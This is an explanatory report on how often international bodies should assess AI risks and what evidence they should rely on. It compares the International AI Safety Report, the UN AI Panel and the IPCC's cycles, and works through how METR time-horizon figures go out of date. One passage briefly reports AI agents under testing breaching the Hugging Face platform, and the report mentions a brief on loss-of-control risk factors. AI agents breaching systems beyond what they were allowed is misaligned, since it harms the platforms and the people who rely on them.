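# How often and to what evidence standard an international body should assess AI risks

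## What an international AI assessment is and who produces one

A scientific assessment is a structured expert judgement of existing research, written for decision-makers. Governments use assessments when the research is too large or too disputed for a ministry to sort through alone. The best-known examples are the reports of the UN's climate panel. Since 2024 governments have also received assessments of artificial intelligence, which now come from two sources. The UK commissioned the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report) after governments met at Bletchley Park in 2023. The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) in August 2025.

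The Safety Report has so far appeared about once a year, and the UN Panel has a mandate to report annually. Whether a year is the right interval and what evidence the reports should rest on are open questions, and the answer to each limits the possible answers to the other.

### What assessors do

Assessors gather the research on a question, judge how strong it is, and summarise the result for readers who won't read the original papers. The judging distinguishes an assessment from a reading list. The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) gives an example in a passage on jobs. One study that the Panel cites found relative employment declines of roughly 15% among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. Another, with Danish data, found effects near zero on employment, hours and wages. The Panel interpreted the gap as evidence that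 the same technology can have different effects under different institutions, rather than averaging the two results or choosing between them. It also listed labour-market effects among the subjects on which research does not yet allow a clear conclusion. The two studies may differ for other reasons, such as method, and readers rely on the assessors to weigh these explanations.

Nobody on the UN Panel had to run either study. Testing a model is separate work, in which someone runs the system on a set of tasks and records what it does, often with access that only the developer can grant. When the Panel reports that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months, it is citing another group's measurement. An assessment therefore has the same weaknesses as the tests it relies on, and reading the literature carefully can't fix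 them. The Panel itself says that the companies being evaluated largely design the safety evaluations, and that government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share.

An international AI assessment also differs from a company inspection. An inspector can demand documents or entry and checks one firm against a fixed standard. The founding texts of the two AI bodies give neither of them such powers, and neither body makes rules. The UN Panel "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy", according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. Some governments want a body that would do more. In September 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres drew attention to a call for states to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds, as dpa-AFX reported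 in *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. Such an institution would be a different kind of body, though it would presumably use assessments to decide where to set the thresholds.

International assessments are usually meant to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", which means that assessors may describe the likely consequences of each option but leave the choice to governments. One example is the UN Panel's comparison of open and closed AI models, which a minister could use to support either. If a developer keeps a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and on which the model runs) private, outsiders have no control over the model and the developer has the most power to curb misuse, though the Panel considers even that power insufficient at present. If the developer publishes the weights, outsiders gain control and the developer loses almost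 all of that power.

In the same report, the Panel calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between developers, states and scientists, and says that the global South needs proactive investment. Both statements come close to advice, and the UN has a stake in the first. The Safety Report has a more explicit rule. Its principles and procedures, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), commit it to neutrality on policy and bar recommendations.

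### Three tests of an assessment

An assessment can be right and still change nothing. Cash and colleagues (2003), in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development*, argued that efforts to put science to use are more likely to work when they strengthen three qualities of the information at the same time. They drew on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*, an article on how scientists communicate in volcanic crises. The definitions below follow *From regional climate models to usable information*, with "relevance" in place of the original "salience":

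- **Credibility:** the information meets the standards of plausibility and technical adequacy that scientists themselves accept.
- **Relevance:** it bears on the decisions its users face, which for a fast-moving subject means that it must also arrive in time.
- **Legitimacy:** its producers worked fairly and without bias, and took account of the values and concerns of the different parties.

A report can meet two of these criteria and fail the third. In the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, an international committee of experts reports once every five years. The 2026 edition is the third, as Smith (2026) notes in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, and the previous one dates from 2021. A ministry drafting rules for chatbots in 2025 would have found that the latest edition was finished before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Even if the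 science was sound and the process fair, the report would have failed on relevance for that ministry, because it contained nothing about how people were using the product the ministry had to regulate. This is no great criticism of AI100, which set out to follow the field over a century.

Doing better on one test can also mean doing worse on another. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments want assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be believed. He thinks institutions that lose this balance also lose their authority. The two AI bodies balance these demands differently.

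### The Safety Report

After the Bletchley summit, the UK asked Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair the report. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in 2026. His Expert Advisory Panel consists of nominees from 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies) and the UN, according to *International AI Safety Report* (2024), a UK government notice on the panel and the rules.

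Under the rules that the UK government published for the first two versions, the Chair appoints the writers and decides the scope, content and final wording. The advisers comment on drafts and meet at least twice for each report. The Chair and the secretariat try to bring the advisers to agreement, and the Chair decides if they can't agree. An adviser who still disagrees can have the dissent printed in a footnote or an appendix, so a government can record its objection but cannot block any of the text.

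The report covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task. According to The Standard's *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns*, the 2026 edition sorts the risks into misuse, malfunctions, and systemic risks, which come from wide deployment. Editions have come out shortly before the AI summits that followed Bletchley, in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and no permanent forum receives them. The UK government (2025) agreed with the participating countries to provide the secretariat until they settle on a long-term international one.

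### The UN Panel and resolution 79/325

The UN Panel has a firmer legal basis. The UN General Assembly set out the Panel's duties in Resolution 79/325, the *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* of the Panel and a companion forum (2025). The Panel must synthesise and analyse existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI in one annual summary report. It may add thematic briefs, which are short reports on a single subject, when it thinks they are necessary. Its Co-Chairs also update the General Assembly up to twice a year, in a session where states can give their views.

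The 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees may not serve. Members must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest at nomination and afterwards, but a disclosed conflict does not necessarily disqualify them. One member, Joelle Barral, is an executive at Google DeepMind, according to The Straits Times article *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. The Secretary-General recommended the 40 after an open call that drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The resolution requires one Co-Chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The members elected Bengio, of Canada, and Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate from the Philippines.

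The UN Panel's members control the text collectively, and the Panel says their findings need no UN review or approval. The members describe the preliminary report of July 2026 as reflecting a "broad consensus", which means that no member has to endorse every point.

The UN Panel has a wider scope than the Safety Report. Its seven domains include the science of AI, the economy, human rights and child safety, and it must cover benefits as well as dangers. However, the resolution limits the Panel to the non-military domain, which excludes autonomous weapons. The Panel also excludes chemical and biological misuse where it concerns the military. It still covers misuse by non-state actors, although it says research has not yet established the actual extent of this misuse.

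The Panel's companion forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, meets annually for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. Governments attend alongside companies, researchers and civil society, and the Panel presents its annual report there. The Dialogue has no regulatory powers either. The first substantive session was in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, five days after the Panel launched its report, which left delegations little time to read it. The second is due in New York in May 2027, according to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*.

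Minkara writes for the UN Information Center in Washington that the Panel members' term runs from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, long enough for them to produce three annual reports. But the General Assembly may decide whether to continue the Panel's terms of reference before that term ends, at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. The decision would be part of a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement from which the Panel grew. States will then have two annual reports to judge by, and the Panel calls the first one preliminary.

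Governments that receive both assessments should be careful about treating them as independent opinions. Bengio leads one and co-chairs the other, and the UN Panel's report repeatedly cites the Safety Report, including on safety testing. When the two agree, it may be partly because they share a source.

### Four schedules, and the time that checking takes

The interval of an assessment is the time between one full report and the next. Four schedules are worth comparing:

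- **Annual:** a full report every year, as the General Assembly requires of the UN Panel.
- **Two-yearly:** a full report every second year. Neither AI body works this way at present.
- **Multi-year:** several years between reports, as with AI100's five or the long cycles of the climate panel.
- **Event-driven:** a report that starts because something has happened. The body may decide this for itself, or it may have fixed a trigger in advance, a condition that starts the work automatically.

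A body can produce both annual and event-driven reports. The UN Panel publishes an annual report, and in September 2026 it also issued a thematic brief on a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was testing.

The schedule and the evidence rules affect each other, because checking evidence takes time. Let *I* be the interval between editions and *L* the production lag, which runs from the last date on which the authors accept new evidence to the day of publication. Just before the next edition appears, the evidence in the current one is at least *I* + *L* old. To use invented figures, an interval of 12 months and a lag of 4 make that 16 months. If the body accepts only peer-reviewed papers, and journals take 9 months to review and publish one, the newest research in the report is 25 months old by the time the next edition replaces it. Two more months of outside review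 would make it 27. Each stricter rule on evidence therefore makes the report more credible but less relevant. A shorter interval recovers some of that relevance but leaves the authors less time for checking before the next deadline.

In its rules for the Safety Report, the UK government chose a standard of evidence to fit the timetable. It wrote that not all sources would be peer-reviewed, because the field moves quickly, and asked the writers to cite only high-quality ones. The writers must therefore judge the quality of unreviewed papers themselves instead of relying on journals to check them.

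Another option is to publish early and label each report to show how much checking it has been through. In a proposal for the UN Panel's design, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) suggested semi-annual and ad hoc reports alongside a comprehensive annual report. The faster reports would be published as preliminary drafts once a working group had approved them, and would become final after consultation with a committee of experts. The UN Panel has done something similar. It issued its September brief as an "advance unedited version" (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). It also called its first annual report, which members wrote within four months of their first meeting, a baseline for wider consultation with outside experts.

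In Resolution 79/325, the General Assembly required the Panel to report every year and tied the report to a meeting whose date the Panel does not control. It asked for "scientific credibility and rigour" but left the Panel to decide which sources qualify and how much review they need. The Panel can set a demanding standard of evidence, provided that it can finish the checking within the year.

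## How quickly findings about AI go out of date

Some findings about AI lose most of their value within months, while others hold for years, so the right interval between editions of a report may differ from chapter to chapter. Measurements of what the best systems can do go out of date fastest. For these, we can use simple arithmetic to show how much further out of date they become with each extra month between editions.

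### The arithmetic of an ageing number

As before, *L* is the production lag and *I* is the interval between editions. A report's newest evidence is therefore *L* + *I* old just before the next edition comes out. If governments consult the report evenly over its life, that evidence is on average *L* + *I*/2 old when they use it.

Now suppose that the report prints the latest value of something that doubles every *D* months. Just before the next edition appears, the true value is larger than the printed one by a factor of

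2^((*L* + *I*)/*D*)

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's figure of four to seven months for certain software tasks gives a range for *D*. The measurement comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, called the time horizon. A system's 50% time horizon is how long people typically take to do tasks that the system completes half the time.

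To find an AI system's time horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs the system on each task six times and fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the time people took. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the task takes people, not how long the system works, according to METR's online tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks it can do, a system usually finishes several times faster than a person.

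The table assumes a three-month production lag, which seems reasonable because the benchmark chart in the UN Panel's July 2026 report ends in spring 2026.

| Interval | Average age of evidence | Age just before replacement | Understatement if *D* = 4 months | Understatement if *D* = 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | 9 months | 4.8 times | 2.4 times |
| 12 months | 9 months | 15 months | 13 times | 4.4 times |
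| 24 months | 15 months | 27 months | 108 times | 14 times |

If a report's latest reading is two hours, the true figure just before the next annual edition would be about 27 hours in the fast case and 9 hours in the slow case. If editions came out every two years, the fast-case figure would reach 215 hours, more than five working weeks, before the report was updated.

A six-monthly update to an annual report cuts the worst case from a factor of 13 to about 5, or from 4.4 to 2.4, but only for the measures it covers. Findings on subjects it leaves out still age for the full 15 months.

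Shortening the lag before publication also helps. Cutting a month from the lag reduces the findings' maximum age by as much as cutting a month from the interval between reports, and reduces their average age by twice as much. However, it leaves a month less for checking, whereas a shorter interval requires more frequent reports.

### How solid the doubling time is

The model rests on one measure and assumes that its trend continues. That trend has held up fairly well to reanalysis. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR's analysis treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one human tester and another would shift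 them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. On this evidence, a government can trust an estimate of how quickly a horizon measurement goes out of date more than the measurement itself. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger testers, the doubling time could change too, but this possible bias remains untested.

METR's estimates are least certain for the best systems. METR needs tasks that a system fails as well as tasks that it solves, and the strongest systems fail few of its tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. METR put its horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is 13 times the bottom, so even on the day it came out, the estimate had as much uncertainty as 15 months of ageing would add in the fast case.

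In May 2026 METR added a warning to its tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. At either doubling time, a horizon of 12 hours in February reaches 16 hours within three months, so the warning came about when the model would predict. Because of this limit, the tasks METR was then using could not have confirmed the largest factors in the table.

METR has since added more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The longer tasks should raise the level of capability METR can measure, but they don't remove the difficulty of measuring it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's own account of the November update, adds that these capabilities are getting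 harder to measure.

A time horizon 13 times as long doesn't mean that an AI system is 13 times as capable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for the AI systems than tasks that take 2 minutes. Lengthening the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than lengthening it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

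It is less clear how far the doubling time applies outside software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examines other kinds of task, including self-driving and computer use, with data that were often less robust. METR describes the trends as similarly exponential but at different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, because the tasks are contrived and the human testers are a small, biased sample. METR concedes a good part of the criticism of its tasks, which it describes as much cleaner than real work.

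Naam gives more recent evidence for a similar complaint in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. By his calculation, AI systems succeed 80% of the time on real tasks that take about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from benchmarks give task lengths 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also finds that the task length at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implies.

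If Naam is right, figures for real research work go out of date more slowly than the table suggests. But his OpenAI number depends on an adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks, and staff may give better systems harder work, which would hide some of the improvement.

There is also evidence that the trend could speed up. METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic and found that the company's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If a similar acceleration cut a four-month doubling time to two months, an annual report would be out by a factor of about 180 by the time the next one replaced it.

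One company's index is weak evidence for that, and Naam thinks much of the public acceleration was Anthropic catching up with its rivals. It may matter more for an assessment that METR's evidence included three models Anthropic had not released. An assessor who relies on public models is already behind the developers on the cutoff date for evidence.

### What overtook the Safety Report

The Safety Report's first two editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026, 13 months apart, which allows a rough test of the model. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, put the horizon of the best systems at about 40 minutes in January 2025. Just before the second edition, the leading system was OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with a horizon of about six hours on Lee's figures, a ninefold rise. Over 13 months, the model predicts a 9.5-fold rise if the horizon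 doubles every four months and a 3.6-fold rise if it doubles every seven, so the fast case fits well.

The first edition couldn't have included the 40-minute figure, because METR didn't publish the measure until March 2025. A long interval between editions can leave readers without new measures as well as the latest results.

The first edition's account of AI training also went out of date quickly. At the time, reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in steps, were new and their implications uncertain. By October 2025 developers were training all major general-purpose models this way, and Bengio and colleagues called them "background infrastructure". Rather than wait for the next edition, Bengio and its lead writers, Clare and Prunkl, published a Key Update, a short report on selected subjects, on 15 October. *First key update* (2025), from Australia's Department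 of Industry, Science and Resources, lists better performance in mathematics, coding and scientific research among its main findings.

The second edition had less luck with its timing. METR added GPT-5.2 to its tracker on 4 February 2026, and on 20 February it added Claude Opus 4.6, with an estimated horizon twice as long. Any leading figure that the edition could have taken from METR was out of date before the month ended. Progress comes in jumps when developers release new systems, and the model's smooth curve doesn't show those jumps. Even a monthly report could have come out two weeks too early to include Opus 4.6.

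Scores on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI systems, changed about as fast. The first two columns of scores below come from Bengio and colleagues, and the last comes from the UN Panel.

| Benchmark | Start of 2025 | October 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from over 100 fields) | about 5% | about 25% | 45% |
| FrontierMath (problems that take experts hours or days) | about 10% | about 25% | 88% |
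| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions) | about 75% | 85% | about 95% |

The UN Panel gives higher starting figures, 8% for Humanity's Last Exam and 19% for FrontierMath in January 2025, so the two groups may have counted different results. That could explain part of the jump from 25% to 88%, but the October figure would be a poor guide to the following spring under any plausible way of counting.

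AI systems improved more on GPQA Diamond than its relatively steady scores suggest. The share of wrong answers fell by about two-thirds between the last two columns, from 15% to about 5%. Because scores can't exceed 100%, progress near the top adds only a few points, until the best systems all score about the same, which researchers call saturation. The UN Panel notes that saturated tests can't be used to distinguish a very capable model from an even better one.

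At that point, publishing the score more often gains nothing. Someone has to build a harder test, and the new scores won't be comparable with the old. Even revising an existing test can make its scores incomparable with earlier ones. METR's explanatory notes still give GPT-5 a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, while Lee read about 3 hours off METR's chart in April 2026. METR (2026) had enlarged its set of tasks and re-estimated 14 models in January, then corrected an error in its analysis in March.

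Assessors can also inherit a delay from their sources. The highest label on the axis of the UN Panel's time-horizon chart is four hours. More than four months before the Panel published, METR had estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours. The Panel adapted the chart from a page by the research group Epoch AI, and presumably adopted an earlier cut-off date as a result. So a particular finding can be more out of date than the report as a whole.

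The UN Panel dealt with old evidence better in another passage. It reported that on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, AI agents beat human researchers on tasks of up to two hours, but their success rates fell on eight-hour tasks. It added that capabilities had improved since those results came out, so readers should take them as "a floor, not a ceiling". An annual report could add a similar sentence to every capability score it prints, telling readers which way the score has probably moved.

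### Findings that last longer

In October 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI's aggregate effects on the labour market were limited and that the evidence on productivity was mixed. In July 2026, the UN Panel still called the early productivity evidence mixed and found no clear conclusion on jobs. Over roughly the same period, the best score on the FrontierMath benchmark more than tripled. A ministry that relied only on the October text would have badly underestimated AI's mathematical ability, though its view of the economic evidence would still have been about right.

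This is partly because economies change slowly. Factories had electricity for decades before clear productivity gains appeared, because owners first had to redesign the factories around electric motors. The UN Panel expects something similar with AI, since firms have to invest in data, skills and new ways of working before their output rises.

Researchers also need time to collect and analyse data on jobs, so a finding of "limited effects" may describe the economy of a year or two earlier. The finding stays in successive editions because nothing better has replaced it, though conditions may already have changed. The Panel itself warns that weak effects now don't rule out large ones later. It also says that economic effects will stay hard to measure unless countries update their statistical systems and AI developers give them more access to data. Publishing reports more often would not make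 those effects easier to measure.

Evidence on whether AI rules work also builds up slowly. The Panel counted over 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to company codes, and found that their effect in practice is rarely measured. An assessor who returned to the subject six months later would probably find little to add, because someone would first have to set up the measurement, and the rule would then need time to change what companies do.

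Some findings from randomised trials go out of date faster than others. The UN Panel describes a 2025 trial in which nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye practised mathematics with or without AI. Students with a standard chatbot did 48% better in practice than those without AI, and students with a tutoring system that gave hints did 127% better. However, the students who had relied on the standard chatbot underperformed in a later assessment, a harm that the hints reduced.

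The 48% and 127% figures come from particular systems and would probably change with newer ones. The finding that students learn less when a machine does the work for them depends mostly on how people learn, so it should hold for longer. A body that repeats trial results in later editions should distinguish between these two kinds of result and name the systems the researchers used.

### Whether a newer number would change anything

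A conclusion can still hold after the measurement behind it is out of date. Suppose a government has concluded that AI systems can't yet do a task that takes a skilled person a full working day. If the latest reading is *x*, the threshold is *K* and the doubling time is *D* months, the conclusion holds for *D* × log₂(*K*/*x*) months after the reading. Going from 40 minutes to eight hours takes 3.6 doublings, so the conclusion lasts about 14 months in the fast case and 25 in the slow one. An annual report's evidence is 15 months old when the next edition replaces it, so the conclusion would expire just before the next edition in the fast case and well after it in the slow one.

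The leading estimate passed eight hours in February 2026, 13 months after the 40-minute reading. A threshold of 40 hours, a full working week, would have lasted about 24 or 41 months, depending on the assumed growth rate. If assessors reported how far each reading was from the threshold, governments would have some idea of how long they could rely on that reading.

Broader conclusions can last longer still. In October 2025 Bengio and colleagues said that AI had improved most where answers are easy to check, and was still weak on realistic workplace tests such as simulated customer service. Thirteen months later METR found a similar gap on new tasks. According to Newsroom America, AI systems designed evaluations for METR's researchers, who judged none of them useful, and the systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The gap between checkable work and judgement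 remained even though the time horizons had multiplied.

A conclusion can also last because it rules out very little. Results in 2026 were unlikely to contradict the *International AI safety report 2026* on the pace of AI progress up to 2030. According to a summary of the report by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, progress could slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically.

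Within months, new evidence cast doubt on a conclusion in Anthropic's risk report of August 2026. The company has defined a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one, and the report concluded that the company's models had not reached it. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR then estimated that, as of October, Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI.

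The company may have crossed the threshold in the autumn, may have been wrong in August, or may still be just short, since the range includes values below two. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. An annual assessment that stopped taking evidence in August would have carried the company's conclusion into the following year without qualification.

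That would have mattered, because Anthropic has tied decisions to the line. It plans to have made its AI harder to steal, and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development, by the time it reaches that line. Under a commitment like this, a more recent measurement can change what a developer does.

Many findings don't affect any particular decision, which makes it harder to justify reporting them frequently. During 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind added safeguards to new models, partly because they could not rule out that the models would help people build weapons. They relied on their own assessments, and the Key Update described the safeguards afterwards. Bengio and colleagues give no example of a government decision that depended on the newer figures. There may have been some, and officials may also have used the update to prepare for later decisions.

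The case for frequent assessment is weaker for a labour ministry, since two reports nine months apart gave it much the same information. A national AI regulator that had promised to tighten testing once systems could do a week's work would need METR's latest estimate of the length of tasks systems can complete as soon as that estimate was reliable.

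## Assessments on multi-year cycles: climate, biodiversity and ozone

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) publishes a full assessment every five to seven years, and its latest took eight. An AI report's capability figures would be obsolete after that long. But governments treat the IPCC's findings as common ground in negotiations, and an AI body would want the same authority. The example of the ozone treaty's panels suggests that some of this authority doesn't depend on the long cycle, which would make it easier for an AI body to borrow from the IPCC.

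### One IPCC cycle, step by step

The IPCC has 195 member states and does no research of its own. Each full assessment consists of three working group reports and a synthesis report. Working Group I covers the physical science, Working Group II the impacts and how to adapt to them, and Working Group III the ways to cut emissions. *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 700 selected authors and thousands of reviewers produced the sixth assessment, which runs to around 8,000 pages.

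An IPCC assessment cycle begins when member governments decide to carry out another assessment, as they did in February 2015 for the sixth. *A New Assessment Cycle*, a study of how the IPCC sets up its reports, describes the next steps. Governments elect a bureau, the group of scientists who will lead the work. The chair writes a paper setting out a vision for the cycle, and governments and other organisations comment on it. Experts then hold a scoping meeting, where they draft chapter headings and bullet points for each report. Governments discuss and approve this outline. In the sixth cycle they approved it in September 2017, 31 months after deciding to begin.

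The outline gives governments an early say in the report. According to Livingston's *Reports*, a chapter on how the IPCC writes, participants and scholars generally believe that governments are more likely to accept a report if they agreed on its contents at the start. But the authors then follow a plan that may be four or five years old when they publish. An AI panel that approved its outline in September 2017 would have planned its chapters five years before ChatGPT existed.

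Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors, and the bureau chooses among them, as it did in spring 2018 for the sixth assessment. The authors write a first draft, which outside experts review. Experts and governments then receive a second draft, along with a draft of the summary for policymakers. The authors revise the text again and send the summary to governments for a last round of comments. Finally, government delegates meet the authors and approve the summary line by line. Working Group I's 234 authors dealt with more than 78,000 review comments during this process.

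The authors also have a literature cut-off, and can cite a paper only if a journal has accepted it by that date. For Working Group I, the cut-off was 31 January 2021. The table lists it with the other dates, and the approval dates are from Livingston.

| Step in the sixth cycle | Date | Months since the first decision |
|---|---|---|
| Governments decide to repeat the assessment | February 2015 | 0 |
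| Experts hold the scoping meeting | May 2017 | 27 |
| Governments approve the outline | September 2017 | 31 |
| Literature cut-off for Working Group I | January 2021 | 71 |
| Governments approve Working Group I | August 2021 | 78 |
| Governments approve Working Group II | February 2022 | 84 |
| Governments approve Working Group III | March 2022 | 85 |
| Governments approve the synthesis report | March 2023 | 97 |

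The production lag for Working Group I was only about six months, surprisingly short for such a slow institution. The first two review rounds took place while the authors were still accepting new papers, so they added little to the age of the evidence at publication. Almost a third of the eight-year cycle passed before there was an outline, and the first report took nearly four more years. The other two working groups and the synthesis took the remaining 19 months.

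The IPCC spent part of those eight years producing three special reports before the main ones, and the pandemic delayed it by several months. An AI body could still have two rounds of outside review without waiting eight years between reports. It would have to start the review early and keep accepting evidence during it, so reviewers would see the newest papers late or not at all.

### What the years buy

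A long cycle gives authors time to read the research and reconcile it across disciplines. The IPCC's Working Group I cited more than 14,000 papers. A long cycle also lets more people take part, because IPCC authors are unpaid volunteers with other jobs. Just over half of the lead authors and editors for the seventh assessment come from developing economies or economies in transition, according to Reuters' *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026).

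Governments also come to regard the result as their own. Buck and colleagues argue that the process is valuable partly for the discussions in which scientists from different fields, and then authors and governments, reach a shared account. Negotiators at UN climate talks don't usually challenge that account afterwards. IPCC assessments have informed every major UN climate agreement for three decades, as Reuters notes, and international courts have cited them.

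It's hard to say how much of this authority comes from the length of the cycle. Wide participation probably needs time, since a volunteer at a poorly funded university can't set aside all other work for four intensive months. Government approval seems to need less time. The final meeting lasts a week or two, and delegates could in principle hold one every two years if their ministries had the staff to read the drafts.

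### Where long cycles fail

The best-known gap between the IPCC's timetable and a political decision concerns the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C. Reuters credits IPCC findings with contributing to the goal, but Livingston's account is less flattering. In 2014, while preparing the fifth synthesis report, authors and governments discussed at length whether to include a box on what counts as dangerous climate change, but decided the evidence was too thin. Over the next year, small island states and campaigners pressed for 1.5°C rather than 2°C. IPCC speakers often told negotiators that there was too little information to compare the two, particularly on impacts.

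In December 2015, governments wrote 1.5°C into the Paris Agreement as a target to aspire to and asked the IPCC for a special report on it. Livingston describes IPCC authors who were surprised by such a specific request. The IPCC had to ask researchers to carry out and publish new studies before a cut-off date, and its report appeared in 2018, three years after the decision. An earlier full report might not have helped much, because hardly anyone had done the research. The episode is stronger evidence that assessors sometimes have to call for new research than that they should publish more often.

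The cycle has also been getting longer. By Livingston's approval dates, the gaps between successive Working Group I reports were 66, 62, 73, 79 and 95 months. The 1990 report had around 400 pages, and the 2021 report had more than 1,500. The pandemic explains part of the last gap, but not the trend before it. As the literature grows, each report takes longer to write, and more literature accumulates for the next one to cover.

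The Hindu's *IPCC work on seventh climate assessment threatened by shorter timelines* reports that, before the seventh cycle, an IPCC group on lessons learned collected the views of 66 member countries in a paper that noted the burden these long reports place on authors. The paper also recorded a wish to have IPCC input ready for the global stocktake in 2028, which conflicted with the concern about authors' workload.

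### The deadlock over the seventh assessment

The global stocktake reviews collective progress on climate change every five years under the Paris Agreement. The first ended in 2023, and the sixth synthesis report appeared in time for it. The second is due to end at the COP33 climate summit in late 2028. A five-year review and a scientific cycle of six to eight years will not stay aligned unless the scientific cycle becomes shorter or the reviews become less frequent.

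The IPCC's chair had already discussed matching the two in a 2017 paper, according to *A New Assessment Cycle*, but governments have not agreed to do it. At a meeting in Istanbul in January 2024, they agreed to complete a synthesis report by late 2029 but did not decide when in 2028 or 2029 the three working group reports would be due, according to Hindustan Times' *IPCC to deliver 'synthesis' report only by end of 2029*. In October 2026, in Addis Ababa, they failed for the sixth time running to set those dates, and the chair, Jim Skea, suspended the meeting, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026).

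The remaining disagreement is narrow. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, lists the four options that delegates had reached by the end of the week:

| Option | Working Group I | Working Group II | Working Group III |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
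| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

Nobody proposes to move the physical science report by more than a month. The disagreement is about the reports on impacts and mitigation, whose earliest and latest proposed dates are nine and ten months apart. The summit falls between those dates. If the two reports slip into 2029, negotiators will have to rely on assessments from 2022 with a literature cut-off in autumn 2021, so their evidence on how to cut emissions would be about seven years old.

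Ministers from 35 mostly European and small-island countries wrote that separating UN climate policy from the IPCC's evidence would undermine the global effort, according to AFP's *IPCC Urges End To Deadlock Over Climate Science Reports* (2026). The group of least developed countries also objected to the delay. India, Kenya, Saudi Arabia, Russia and China want more time. Joyce Kimutai, a climate scientist who represents Kenya, told Reuters that a very quick process "wouldn't be inclusive", and supporters of a longer timeline say that researchers with few resources struggle to publish before the cut-off. Russia's economy ministry argued that tying the science to the negotiating calendar threatens the IPCC's independence.

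Some scientists don't believe this is the real reason. Lisa Schipper, an IPCC editor, called the debate a "stalling tactic" by some countries, and supporters of the faster schedule point out that major oil producers are among those asking for delay. Robert Vautard, co-chair of one of the working groups, says he and his colleagues based their plan on the expected workload, and that governments usually approve such a plan in minutes.

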